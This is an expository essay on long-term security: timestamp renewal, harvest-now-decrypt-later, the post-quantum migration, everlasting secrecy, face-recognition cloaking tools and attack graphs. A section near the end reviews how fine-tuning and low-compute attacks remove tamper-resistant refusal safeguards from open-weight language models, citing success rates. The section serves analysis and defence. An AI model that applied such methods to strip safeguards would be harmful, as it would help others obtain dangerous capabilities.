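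The function ρ(t), which limits the programs' total steps by time t, represents steady growth. For the attacker at the beginning of this section, ρ(30) would be about 2⁹¹ if each key took one step. Sudden growth is represented by Mₜ, which gains quantum computers in whatever year the designer thinks they might arrive. The adversary controls the clock but can only move it forward. Once it has used all the steps allowed by the current time, it must let time pass before it can do more.

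ELSA protects the integrity of its records with signatures, timestamps and commitments. A commitment fixes what a record contains without revealing it. The archive renews both the commitments and the timestamps. In the proof, each scheme i has a breakage time tᵢ. Before tᵢ, the scheme must withstand the machines available at tᵢ, and afterwards the adversary may have its secret key.

To get a forged record past a verifier, the adversary has to break at least one scheme before that scheme's breakage time. Its chance of success is at most the sum of its chances against each of them:

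ε ≤ ε₁(w₁) + ε₂(w₂) + … + εₙ(wₙ).

Here wᵢ is the adversary's work up to tᵢ, increased by some overhead from the proof. Geihs and Buchmann tested ELSA on a simulated century in which the archive renewed signatures every two years and commitments every ten. If each renewal uses a new instance of a scheme, the sum has about sixty terms. If each term were one in a trillion, the adversary's total chance over the century would be at most sixty in a trillion.

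For signatures, the proof multiplies the adversary's work by L², where L is the largest number of items that one commitment may cover. The simulated archive grew to 12,000 records, which makes this factor about 2²⁷. The formula therefore gives a useful guarantee only if the signatures resist at least 2²⁷ times the adversary's real work. The factor comes from the method of proof, and no known attack exploits it.

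### What the renewal schedule takes for granted

The proof takes the breakage times as inputs. *PROPYLA* (Geihs, Karvelas and colleagues, 2017) describes a related archive that also hides which records its owner looks up. It bases its breakage times on the predictions of Lenstra and Verheul, which depend partly on a guess about how long DES was adequate. It also assumes that quantum computers will be a considerable threat by 2040. Its schedule uses RSA signatures until 2030 and then XMSS, which researchers expect to withstand quantum computers. The commitments use a 224-bit hash function until 2066, a 256-bit one until 2091 and a 384-bit one after that.

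If a scheme fails sooner than planned, the theorem no longer applies. Suppose the archive intends to replace a signature scheme in 2034, but an attacker breaks it in 2033 and tells nobody. The archive will then renew the attacker's forgeries along with the genuine records. Canetti and colleagues describe the same weakness in their analysis of timestamping. They note that an adversary who obtains a valid forged certificate can keep refreshing it forever, so their guarantee does not ensure that any particular document stays safe indefinitely.

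Geihs handles early failures by requiring the authorities to revoke the certificate of a scheme that breaks before its expiry date. This works only if the authorities learn of the break. Revocation also hurts honest owners who have not renewed yet, because the latest timestamp on their records will no longer pass verification.

The proofs also assume that renewals happen on time. In the security experiment for PROPYLA, whenever the adversary moves the clock forward, the system carries out every renewal scheduled for that interval before the adversary can act again. A real attacker could try to keep the renewal service offline until the old scheme fails, and an archive could run out of money.

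Some slack in the renewal schedule helps against delays. In the scheme that Canetti and colleagues analysed, each signature service issues signatures for one period and continues to verify them for two more. With two-year periods, a record signed on the last possible day can be renewed at any time in the next four years. However, every signature scheme must then remain secure for six years instead of two, so slack protects against an archive that renews late but makes an early break more likely to matter.

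Fast renewal uses less computing power and lets an archive's operators act as soon as they learn that a scheme is weakening, rather than wait for the scheduled date. Near the end of the simulated century, Geihs and Buchmann renewed the timestamps of about 12,000 records in 0.34 seconds, compared with almost 22 minutes under LINCOS, the earlier system they were improving on.

None of this renews secrecy. Both archives therefore split each record among several keepers so that too few shares reveal nothing, however powerful the adversary's computers are. In the ELSA test there were four keepers, and any three of them could rebuild a record. But the shares have to reach the keepers over a network. Geihs and Buchmann would ideally send them over channels that no amount of computing can break, and where those aren't available they recommend AES-256, a symmetric cipher with a 256-bit key. An eavesdropper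 who records enough of the AES-encrypted shares then needs only to break the cipher to rebuild the record, and can wait for better computers to do it.

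## Recorded data that can be decrypted later

An eavesdropper who hopes to read a hospital's records decades from now only needs to copy the encrypted traffic today. The eavesdropper then stores the copy until better computers or methods make it possible to decrypt. Security agencies call this "harvest now, decrypt later". The hospital can't strengthen the copy's encryption later.

Attackers were recording encrypted data to decrypt later before quantum computers existed. Müller-Quade and Unruh's *Long-term Security and Universal Composability* gives the example of VENONA, a project in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart GCHQ stored Russian ciphertexts for years until they could break them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the NSA says attackers are already collecting traffic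 to decrypt with future quantum computers. Outsiders can't easily check this, since copying leaves the traffic unchanged, but storage is cheap enough to make it plausible.

### What the eavesdropper's copy contains

A recorded web session usually contains a public-key exchange, in which two computers agree on a session key, and the data they encrypted with that key. An attacker who breaks the exchange can recover the key and read the data.

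In an older arrangement, the browser chose the session key and sent it encrypted under the server's long-term RSA key. A thief who stole that RSA key in 2030 could decrypt every session recorded while the key was in use. Forward secrecy prevents this. For each session, the browser and server create temporary secrets, derive the session key from them and then erase them. The server's long-term key only signs the exchange to prove that the server is genuine, so stealing it in 2030 wouldn't let a thief decrypt a session recorded in 2026.

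Forward secrecy does not stop an attacker whose computing power grows. The computers have to exchange public values derived from their temporary secrets, and the eavesdropper records those values too. With conventional methods such as Diffie–Hellman, a large quantum computer could calculate the erased secrets from them, but it would have to do this separately for each session. If one session took a week, a machine could open about fifty a year, whereas a week spent on a server's long-term RSA key would open all of that server's sessions. Having to attack each session separately helps protect patients whose records are of no special interest to the attacker, but not someone whose psychiatric record the attacker has singled out.

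Forward secrecy does not protect a stored file whose owner has to keep the key, or later sessions in which someone who has stolen the server's long-term key impersonates the server. US federal agencies must support version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, by 2 January 2030, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026). The public-key exchanges in TLS 1.3 provide forward secrecy, but they resist a quantum computer only if they also use a post-quantum method.

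### Why most signatures can wait longer

An attacker who learns to forge a server's signatures in 2040 can't use them to deceive a browser that finished its session in 2026. Unruh makes this point about quantum key exchange in *Everlasting Multi-Party Computation*, since the parties need signatures only while agreeing on the key. Some signatures, such as those on archived records, have to last longer, but an archive can add a fresh timestamp before the old scheme fails. This works because the people who check a record decide which signatures to accept. They have no similar control over a copied ciphertext, because the attacker decides whether to decrypt it.

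Signatures on firmware, the software built into a device, are harder to renew. A medical scanner may check its updates against a public key fixed in its hardware. If nobody can replace that key, the scanner will accept an update that an attacker forges in 2040. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA wants owners of US national security systems, such as those for intelligence and military command, to prioritize quantum-resistant firmware signatures because the hardware may be hard or impossible to update after purchase.

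### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test of whether an organisation is starting too late. Let x be the number of years its data must stay secret, y the years it needs to replace its encryption, and z the years until attackers can break the old encryption. Some of its data will be exposed if

x + y > z.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years, switching to new encryption takes seven, and the old encryption will be broken in fifteen. Ten plus seven is 17, so the hospital will finish switching two years too late. Records encrypted after year 5 must stay secret past year 15, so those encrypted between year 5 and the switch in year 7 are at risk. An attacker who had recorded them could read a record from year 6 during the last year it must stay secret, and one from the end of year 7 during the last two.

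If the hospital completed the migration in five years instead of seven, records that must stay secret for ten years or less would not be at risk. For records that must stay secret for thirty years, the period at risk is 30 + 7 − 15, or 22 years, and it began fifteen years before the migration started. A faster migration can shorten only the seven years still to come.

Estimates vary widely for both y, the time migration will take, and z, the time until quantum computers can break current encryption. NIST says that past migrations of this kind took 10 to 20 years from standardisation to full integration. It published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024, so at the same pace this migration would finish between 2034 and 2044. National Law Review's *Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue* reports that Google and some others in the industry say the break could come as early as 2029,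 while many experts expect it in the 2030s. Mondaq's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* gives a range of five to twenty years. Even if migration ends in 2034, records encrypted just before then that must stay secret for ten years need protection until 2044, and only the latest of these estimates puts the break that late.

The inequality treats a migration as a single event, but a hospital can move its most sensitive records first and reduce y for them to perhaps a year. Dustin Moody, head of NIST's post-quantum project, said the harvesting threat could lead organisations to migrate long-lived or highly sensitive data first, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report*.

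### How far the migration had got in 2026

NIST finalised its transition timetable on 27 October 2026 and kept the draft's dates, so it will deprecate RSA after 2030 and disallow it after 2035. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* explains that users may keep using a deprecated algorithm if they accept the risk, but may not use a disallowed one to apply new protection.

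A June 2026 executive order and a memorandum from the White House budget office set earlier dates for the most sensitive federal systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations with high-value data or critical systems to finish their highest-priority work by 1 January 2031. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Cybersecurity Vendors Are Preparing for the Post-Quantum Era* gives the French dates.

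| Organisations or products | Date | What should be in place | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New US national security systems | January 2027 | NSA-approved quantum-resistant algorithms | Mondaq |
| Products seeking approval from France's cybersecurity agency | From 2027 | Quantum-safe encryption | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Large UK organisations | 2028 | A migration plan | Infosecurity Magazine |
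| Most sensitive US federal systems | End of 2030 | Quantum-resistant key establishment | Help Net Security |
| Most sensitive US federal systems | End of 2031 | Quantum-resistant signatures | Help Net Security |
| Other US federal systems | 2035 | Complete migration | MeriTalk |
| Large UK organisations | 2035 | Complete migration | Infosecurity Magazine |

A federal hospital could meet the 2030 deadline and still, on the last permitted day, send a record encrypted with RSA that must stay confidential for thirty years. That record would be safe only if nobody could break RSA before the end of 2060.

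Progress in moving to post-quantum cryptography has been uneven. Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft aim to finish by 2029, and Apple, AWS, IBM and Meta have started adding NIST's algorithms to their products. But the consultant Gregory Carpenter told Infosecurity Magazine that several large organisations were doing more "quantum signalling" than implementation. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA*, the US Government Accountability Office reported in October that federal agencies had not prepared adequately and, for example, had not fully identified their vulnerable systems.

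The new algorithms might also fail within thirty years. ML-KEM, the standard for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, one of the signature standards, rely on problems about structured lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a quantum attack on some of these problems, which it had found using an unreleased model. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that at the key sizes in use, this attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. The attack matters for much larger keys, because if the standards were scaled up in a certain way, their resistance to quantum attack would increase much more slowly than cryptographers had believed.

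That weakens the usual remedy for growing computing power, a longer key. The group still recommends the highest security level that each application can support, and it expects researchers to improve the attack soon. Anthropic called the result "a limited signal" that structured lattices might have weaknesses, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, reported that Anthropic's researchers had already used an AI model to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. No system in production was affected.

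The review group recommends continuing the migration, since a far smaller quantum computer could break RSA. It also recommends agile systems, whose owners can replace an algorithm quickly, and hybrids, which combine several schemes. Agility protects only future traffic. If an eavesdropper records a session in 2027 that relies on ML-KEM alone, replacing ML-KEM in 2035 does not protect that session. A hybrid protects recorded sessions too, because the attacker has to break every scheme in it.

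For a record that must stay secret for thirty years, it matters which algorithm is combined with ML-KEM in a hybrid. A conventional algorithm is useful if someone finds an attack on ML-KEM that runs on ordinary computers, but it would add little protection against a large quantum computer. A second post-quantum scheme based on different mathematics would add more. One candidate is HQC, which NIST chose in 2025 as a backup to ML-KEM.

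### Secrecy from an attacker who later has unlimited power

Every step in this migration depends on a guess about what attackers will be able to compute decades from now. Everlasting security avoids that guess by requiring the secret to stay safe from an adversary whose computing power is limited while the protocol runs and unlimited afterwards. Designers then only have to judge which problems are hard today. The adversary's capability set C(t) is limited until the protocol ends and then includes every possible computation.

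In 2007, Müller-Quade and Unruh formally defined this idea as long-term universal composability. They compare the real protocol with an ideal one, in which a perfectly trusted party carries out the task. A program called the environment supplies the inputs, interacts with the adversary, and finally outputs everything it has seen. In the ideal version, a simulator replaces the adversary and must produce the same view without attacking anything.

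The environment, adversary and simulator all have limited computing power. The protocol is secure if, for every adversary, some simulator makes the two outputs so alike that even an observer with unlimited computing power has only a negligible chance of telling them apart. Ordinary computational security requires this only for observers with limited power. A protocol that meets the definition also stays secure as part of a larger system.

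Public-key encryption cannot meet this standard with any key length. An eavesdropper needs little computing power to record the public key and the ciphertext. After the protocol ends, when the eavesdropper's computing power is unlimited, the eavesdropper can encrypt every possible message with every possible random choice until one result matches the recorded ciphertext. The recipient must be able to decrypt reliably, so the probability that a ciphertext fits two different messages is negligible, and the match reveals the message.

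Symmetric encryption can meet the standard only if the key is as long as all the messages together. Two clinics that exchanged a terabyte of random bits on a disk could encrypt a million one-megabyte records, provided they never used any bit twice. Unruh notes that people who have to meet in person to exchange a key anyway could exchange one long enough for this kind of encryption.

### Which set-ups permit which tasks

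The same difficulty arises in other tasks, including oblivious transfer, in which a sender offers two messages and the receiver learns one of them without the sender finding out which. Parties can build any joint computation from oblivious transfer. A participant may follow the protocol honestly, save everything it has seen, and analyse it later with unlimited computing power. A protocol with everlasting security must therefore be secure even against a participant who follows it honestly but has unlimited computing power from the start. No oblivious transfer protocol can achieve this with ordinary messages alone.

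Trusted help at the start, such as a public-key infrastructure or a signature card, changes what is possible. A public-key infrastructure lets everyone know which public key belongs to whom. A signature card signs messages for its owner without revealing its secret key to anyone, even the owner. The table combines the results of Müller-Quade and Unruh with those Unruh published in 2013.

| Set-up | Possible with long-term security | Impossible |
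| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary channels and a public-key infrastructure | Some joint computations, if they run on their own | Secret messages, composable commitments, oblivious transfer |
| Ordinary channels and signature cards | Commitments and zero-knowledge arguments, if the parties already have secure channels | Secret messages, oblivious transfer |
| Quantum channels and a public-key infrastructure | Secret messages | Oblivious transfer |
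| Quantum channels and signature cards | Secret messages, commitments, oblivious transfer and general joint computation | |

The joint computations in the first row come from *Secure Computability of Functions in the IT Setting with Dishonest Majority*, by Künzler, Müller-Quade and Raub. The paper shows exactly which functions a group can compute when most of its members may be corrupt. In general, the protocols can't prevent a corrupt party from learning the result and then stopping the others from getting it.

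A signature card can do more than a public-key infrastructure because it receives information that nobody else sees. With RSA, the public key determines the secret key, so an attacker with unlimited computing power can eventually calculate every secret the infrastructure gave out. To commit to a value with a card, Alice must have the card sign it, then prove that she has a valid signature without revealing the value or the signature. Even an unlimited attacker cannot recover the value from the network traffic. In the security proof, the simulator controls the card and can read the value there.

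Two parties can use a quantum channel to create a secret key because an eavesdropper who measures the photons disturbs them, and the parties can notice. They then use the key once, to encrypt their messages. But they still have to trust their equipment. *Security in quantum cryptography* (Portmann and Renner, 2021) gives the example of a source that sometimes emits two photons with the same value, which may leave one for the eavesdropper. A security proof that overlooks the second photon doesn't apply to that device, and the flaw doesn't depend on the attacker's computing power.

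Combining secure parts can also produce an insecure protocol. Some commitments hide their value even from an unlimited attacker, but rely on the sender's limited computing power to prevent cheating. Such a commitment has everlasting security on its own, because a sender who learns to cheat years later can no longer deceive anyone. Known quantum protocols build oblivious transfer from ideal commitments, but if these real commitments replace the ideal ones, an unlimited attacker can guess one of the two parties' inputs.

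### Limits on memory, copying and time

The bounded-storage model assumes a limit on the attacker's memory instead of its computing power. Suppose a transmitter sends out random bits faster than anyone can store them all. Two clinics use a short shared key to choose a few thousand positions in the stream, and save only the bits at those positions. An attacker who can store half the stream must decide what to keep without knowing the positions, and will miss about half of the clinics' bits. The clinics can use their saved bits to produce a new key about which the attacker knows almost nothing. Learning the short key or buying more disks afterwards doesn't help the attacker, because it can no longer record the bits it missed.

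Some methods of agreeing on the short key are unsafe for the clinics. Müller-Quade and Unruh cite a bounded-storage protocol that remains secure if the short key leaks afterwards, but fails if the parties obtained that key from a computationally secure key exchange. In that case, the attacker has the key in encrypted form while the stream is passing.

There is also a quantum version, which limits the attacker's quantum memory. Unruh objects that people would have to stop using it once such memory became cheap. By contrast, if someone breaks the mathematical problem behind one of his own protocols, its users can probably switch to another problem. In both cases, sessions that ended earlier stay secret.

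Certified deletion requires the recipient's cooperation, but it doesn't depend on a limit to the attacker's memory. It works because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. In one approach, the sender stores secret bits in some qubits using one basis (a way of writing and reading a bit) and check bits in the others using a second basis. Reading a qubit in the wrong basis gives a random result and destroys the original bit. To delete the ciphertext, the recipient reads every qubit in the second basis and returns the results, which the sender compares with the check bits. Since the recipient doesn't know which qubits hold which bits, trying to keep the secret bits would almost certainly spoil some of the check bits.

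*Certified Everlasting Functional Encryption* (Hiroka, Morimae and colleagues, 2022) extended this kind of guarantee to public-key encryption. Once the recipient has issued a valid certificate, the message stays secret even if the recipient gains unlimited computing power and obtains the secret key. The proof for one of the paper's two constructions treats a hash function as perfectly random. The other construction avoids this assumption, but its certificate is a quantum state.

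A recipient may refuse to issue a deletion certificate, although the sender can penalise a recipient who refuses. Certified deletion therefore suits a hospital that lends data to a contractor better than one that fears an eavesdropper. The contractor could also decrypt the data and copy it before deleting the ciphertext. Functional encryption limits that damage because the key reveals only a chosen result, such as an average, not the records themselves.

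In *Keyless secrecy against bounded adversaries*, Broadbent, Kapshikar and Rochette (2026) require neither a shared key nor a hard mathematical problem. Their adversary has unlimited computing power before and after the transmission. During the transmission, it must forward something to the recipient by a fixed deadline, and until then it can run a circuit with at most p operations.

The sender adds extra qubits, all set to zero, to the message and scrambles everything with a publicly known circuit. The encoding takes slightly more than two qubits for each bit of the message. The recipient reverses the circuit and accepts the message only if all the extra qubits are zero. An eavesdropper knows the circuit too, but can't unscramble the message, read it and scramble it again before the deadline. The sender and recipient have no deadline, so they can run a larger circuit. Broadbent and colleagues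 prove that for every limit that grows only polynomially with the message length, a suitable circuit exists and is efficient to run.

No scheme with ordinary bits could offer this, however short the deadline, because the eavesdropper could copy the bits, forward the originals and decode the copy years later. Using qubits isn't enough on its own. In the encoding used for quantum key distribution, anyone who knows a qubit's basis can copy its bit without disturbing it, and here all the instructions for decoding are public.

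The guarantee covers only messages that the recipient accepts. An eavesdropper can keep the original qubits and forward meaningless ones. The recipient will almost certainly notice and reject the message, but the eavesdropper can still decode the original later. A careful sender would therefore send a random key first and use it only after the recipient confirms that it arrived. That confirmation must be authenticated.

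The recipient can enforce the deadline, but not a limit on the eavesdropper's memory. However, the number of operations the eavesdropper can complete before the deadline depends on the speed of their machine. As machines get faster, new messages will need larger circuits or shorter deadlines. Messages that the recipient has already accepted stay secret, because the eavesdropper had to give up the original qubits before the faster machine arrived.

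## Photographs and model weights that cannot be protected again after release

Someone who posts a photograph online can't change the copies other people have saved, just as a hospital can't re-encrypt traffic that an eavesdropper has recorded. The same applies once a developer publishes a language model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. Any protection in the photograph or the weights is therefore a fixed defence, which the owner has to choose before release.

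### How Fawkes and LowKey alter a photograph

A face-recognition system usually passes each photograph through a feature extractor, a neural network that turns a face into a list of numbers. Two photographs of the same person should give similar lists. To identify a stranger, the system computes a list from the stranger's photograph and looks for the nearest one in a database, which a company may have built from named photographs copied from the web.

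Fawkes, a free program from the University of Chicago, puts misleading lists into that database. Suppose a nurse wants to post holiday pictures without helping a stalker to identify her from a snapshot. As Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, explain, the program takes a photograph x_T of someone who looks very different and searches for a small change δ to the nurse's photograph x:

minimise Dist(Φ(x_T), Φ(x ⊕ δ)) subject to |δ| < ρ.

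Here Φ is the feature extractor, Dist is the distance between two lists, and ρ limits how visible the change may be. Friends see the same picture as before, but the extractor gives it a list close to the other person's. The stalker's snapshot is unaltered, so its list is far from those stored under the nurse's name, and the system names someone else. (Researchers call this a poisoning attack and the nurse the attacker. In the terms used here she is the defender, and the company is the adversary.)

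The nurse doesn't know which extractor the company uses, so Fawkes designs its changes to photographs using a publicly available one. The changes are meant to mislead other extractors too. Shan and colleagues reported at least 95 per cent protection regardless of how the company trained its system, and 100 per cent against services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. *LowKey* (2021), which describes a similar tool, warns that specially engineered systems may get round the tool's alterations.

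### Recognisers that came later

A company that has copied the nurse's pictures can try new extractors on them for years. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that her alterations therefore have to mislead every extractor that anyone builds for as long as she resembles those pictures. That can be ten years, since a system trained on pictures of someone at 20 can reliably recognise them at 30.

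They describe the contest as a game in rounds. In each round the nurse posts newly altered pictures, and the company may train on everything it has collected so far. Suppose that in round 8 the company finds a method that defeats all the alterations used through round 5. It can train on the pictures from those five rounds and ignore the rest, so a better alteration in round 9 doesn't help the nurse.

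The experiments used more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each trial, one celebrity altered every picture that the company could collect. The researchers measured how often the system then misidentified unaltered pictures of that person, and averaged the results over 20 people. The figures for the retrained system come from *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, a later ICLR Blogposts review of the work.

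| Feature extractor | Tool | Error with altered pictures | Error without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebFace | Fawkes or LowKey | 55–77% | 8% |
| WebFace, retrained on altered pictures | Fawkes or LowKey | 5–8% | 5–8% |
| CLIP | LowKey | 29% | 17% |
| CLIP, further trained on faces | LowKey | 16% | 8% |

To retrain WebFace, the researchers ran the public tools on pictures of 265 other people and taught the extractor that each person's altered and original pictures showed the same person. They didn't need to know how the tools worked inside. They also trained a detector that recognised altered pictures with 99.8 per cent precision and recall, so a company could discard those pictures if it had others.

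CLIP is a general image model from OpenAI that nobody had trained to resist these tools. LowKey still doubled the adapted version's error, but a stalker with several snapshots would soon learn the nurse's name.

A new version of Fawkes didn't protect people who had already released pictures altered by the old one. Version 1.0, released in April 2021, raised the error of the extractor it targeted to 100 per cent. But the error was only 6 per cent when half of a person's pictures carried the original alteration from 2020 and half carried the new one.

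The release dates support the argument about waiting less than the researchers suggest. Fawkes 1.0 failed against an extractor called MagFace, but MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. These failures show that alterations often don't work against an unfamiliar extractor, whether or not it is newer.

Another of their experiments, on everyday images rather than faces, isolates the effect of time better. The researchers altered images to mislead four models that were state of the art in 2015, then tested later models on them. A model from December 2015 classified 8 per cent of the altered images correctly, compared with 76 per cent of the originals. For a model from October 2020, the figures were 57 and 83 per cent. Progress between those dates was uneven, but an attacker who waited five years would have recovered most of the accuracy lost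 to the alteration.

### The tool makers' replies

The Fawkes team had answered part of this objection before the paper appeared. In 2020 the head of Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photographs, suggested that his company could train its system on pictures altered by Fawkes. Ben Zhao, one of the tool's creators, told UChicago CS, his department's news service, that this would corrupt the system, because the company wouldn't know which pictures were altered. The retraining experiment avoids that problem, because a company that runs the tool on its own pictures knows which ones are altered.

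Zhao also expected altered pictures to eventually outnumber people's older ones. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single unaltered picture could greatly reduce the protection, and pointed out that a company could use only pictures posted before the tools existed.

According to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026), the Fawkes team saw signs in early 2021 that Microsoft had trained its service against the tool, and quickly updated Fawkes. But the update could protect only photos that people hadn't yet posted. *SoK* (2021), a survey of such tools by members of the Fawkes team, accepts that a recognition system that keeps adapting may always, or eventually, defeat this kind of alteration. *DivTrackee versus DynTracker* (2025) proposes more varied alterations against recognisers that change over time, though users still have to apply them before uploading.

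ICLR Blogposts notes that the paper's reviewers were reluctant to accept such a final conclusion, and it favours technical tools as a stopgap until legislation arrives. A stopgap would do little for the nurse, whose pictures from this year could identify her ten years from now. It would make sense if the harm ended quickly.

### Safeguards inside open models

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests. A developer that hosts its model can also filter inputs and outputs, and update the filters when someone gets past them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) explains that this doesn't work for open weights because users run their own copies. The only safeguards that remain are those in the weights, which users can change.

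People usually change a model's released weights by fine-tuning, or training the model further on a fairly small set of examples. A hospital might do this to teach a model its style of discharge letter. Refusal training mostly changes how a model responds to a request and leaves the knowledge behind the answer in place. Further training can change the response again, sometimes in a few steps and sometimes without the user intending it.

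Two methods from 2024, RepNoise and TAR, were meant to last longer. Both push the model's internal representation of dangerous material towards random noise, and TAR adds a second stage of training to make this hard to reverse. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, tested it against 28 attack variants and claimed it could resist up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

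In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated some of the original tests on the published models. They ran each attack five times, varying only the random choices made during training. The tests of TAR measured the model's accuracy on four-way multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25 per cent. In the original tests, two of three attacks had failed completely and the third had reached about 45 per cent. In the new tests, the best run of each attack exceeded 60 per cent, close to the model's accuracy before it had any safeguard. At two of the three settings tested for RepNoise, the worst run produced a model about as harmful as the unprotected one.

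The original results were within the range of the new ones, so nobody had misreported them, but they measured a single attempt. An attacker who has the weights can start again from the same copy and keep the best result. If each attempt is independent and has a 20 per cent chance of breaking a safeguard, ten attempts have an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of breaking it at least once.

Qi and colleagues also found that the methods had hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored RepNoise's harmful answers, and TAR's model recovered much of its accuracy after training on material the method was not meant to suppress. An early version of TAR scored above 45 per cent without any fine-tuning when the researchers changed the question format and read the full answers. A later version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

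### Results from 2026

Newer work has reached similar conclusions. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* tested recent safeguards against two attacks that need very little computing power. The attacks raised success rates from under 10 per cent to between 16 and 97 per cent, depending on the safeguard and the test. A defence designed to survive fine-tuning may therefore fail against attacks that do not use it.

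*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that training on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken state-of-the-art methods for removing knowledge from models. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes using stronger simulated attacks when training the safeguard. This may make attacks harder, but the developer still has to guess before release how strong real attacks will be.

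Researchers have also started to measure durability more consistently. *TamperBench* (2026) applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models, because earlier studies had used attacks and measures too different to compare. *TamperTest* follows a model throughout fine-tuning instead of checking it only before and after, which is more useful to a developer who wants to know how much work an attacker must do to defeat a safeguard. Qi and colleagues compare claims about a safeguard's durability to a rating for safes, which certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common tools for fifteen minutes. The time limit matters here because an attacker who already has the weights can keep working on them.

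### What an attacker gains by waiting

The company that copied the nurse's photographs may need to wait for a better extractor. An attacker who has a language model's weights usually doesn't have to wait, because existing methods already remove current safeguards. Growth in the attacker's abilities would matter more for a future safeguard that worked at release and had to keep working.

Released models also lose value faster than photographs do. According to *TamperBench*, the best open models are only several months behind the best closed ones. By 2030, an attacker would probably prefer a new open model to one from 2026, unless later developers stopped publishing weights or found safeguards that last.

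How quickly the danger fades depends on what the model knows. Its knowledge of flaws in hospital software becomes much less useful to attackers once hospitals install the fixes. Instructions for making a pathogen could be as dangerous in 2056 as in 2026, even if the model that gives them is outdated by then.

### Choices before release

The surest way to protect a secret is not to release it, but this has drawbacks and isn't always possible. The nurse's employer may require her photograph on its website, and friends may post pictures of her. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that only legislation can protect people in her position. Emily Wenger of the Fawkes team told MIT Technology Review that companies would exploit loopholes in any law, according to UChicago CS's summary of the interview. Both may be right, but a law can restrict what a company does with pictures it already has, which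 no alteration to the pictures can do reliably.

A model's developer can also remove dangerous material before training, so that the weights never contain it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents this kind of filtering as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards into open models. It avoids the weakness that Qi and colleagues found, since fine-tuning on harmless examples can't bring back knowledge that was never there. An attacker would have to supply the missing material. That is an obstacle only if it is hard to find, because a capable model can use information that someone puts in the prompt. Filtering also has a cost for honest users, as a vaccine researcher may need some of the same biology. (Replacing the face in a photograph has similar advantages and drawbacks, as the picture then reveals little about the nurse but no longer looks like her.)

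A developer can postpone the decision to publish a model's weights by releasing the model in stages. It can first offer the model as a hosted service, then give the weights to selected researchers, and publish them only if nothing alarming turns up. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with the smallest version in February and publishing the largest in November. The early stages are useful only if the developer is willing to stop before publishing the weights, because it can't take them back afterward. These stages also give hospitals and software makers time to prepare, but only until a competitor publishes an equally capable model.

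There is still a strong case for publishing weights. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. A security team can adapt one to look for flaws in its own software, including work that a hosted model might refuse. Outsiders can also check the developer's claims, as Qi and colleagues did with published copies of RepNoise and TAR. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls broad access "a meaningful contribution to research and innovation", and notes that even heavily protected closed models are vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

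These benefits probably outweigh the risks for most models, which add little to what an attacker can already do. The judgement is harder when a model could give serious help with a weapon. A developer can judge such a model properly only by testing it with its safeguards removed. In 2025 *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found little public evidence that leading open-weight developers ran such tests. Safeguards in the weights are still worth having for ordinary users. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on discharge letters does not want to remove its refusals, so a safeguard that survives such training would help even if a determined attacker could break it.

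## Attackers who gain access to more machines step by step

A hospital can take a compromised computer back from an intruder, whereas model weights can't be taken back from someone who has downloaded them. How much access the intruder has a year later depends on how many more machines each compromised one lets them access, and on how fast the hospital cleans them.

### From one machine to the next

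Researchers use attack graphs to show which flaws an intruder could combine to get from one computer to another. A vulnerability scanner doesn't show this, since it examines one computer at a time and lists its known flaws. An attack graph links facts about a network, such as "the intruder can run programs on the ward server", through the exploits that make new facts true. Each exploit has preconditions, which must be true for it to work, and effects, which are true afterwards.

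*Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) gives the example of rcp, an old Unix program for copying files between machines. To copy a file to a victim's machine, the intruder needs rcp and command-line access on its current machine, which must have a network connection to the victim and be on the victim's list of trusted machines. The copied files may include the tools for the next exploit.

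The method assumes monotonicity, meaning that no exploit destroys a precondition of another. The intruder therefore never has to give up one capability to gain a new one.

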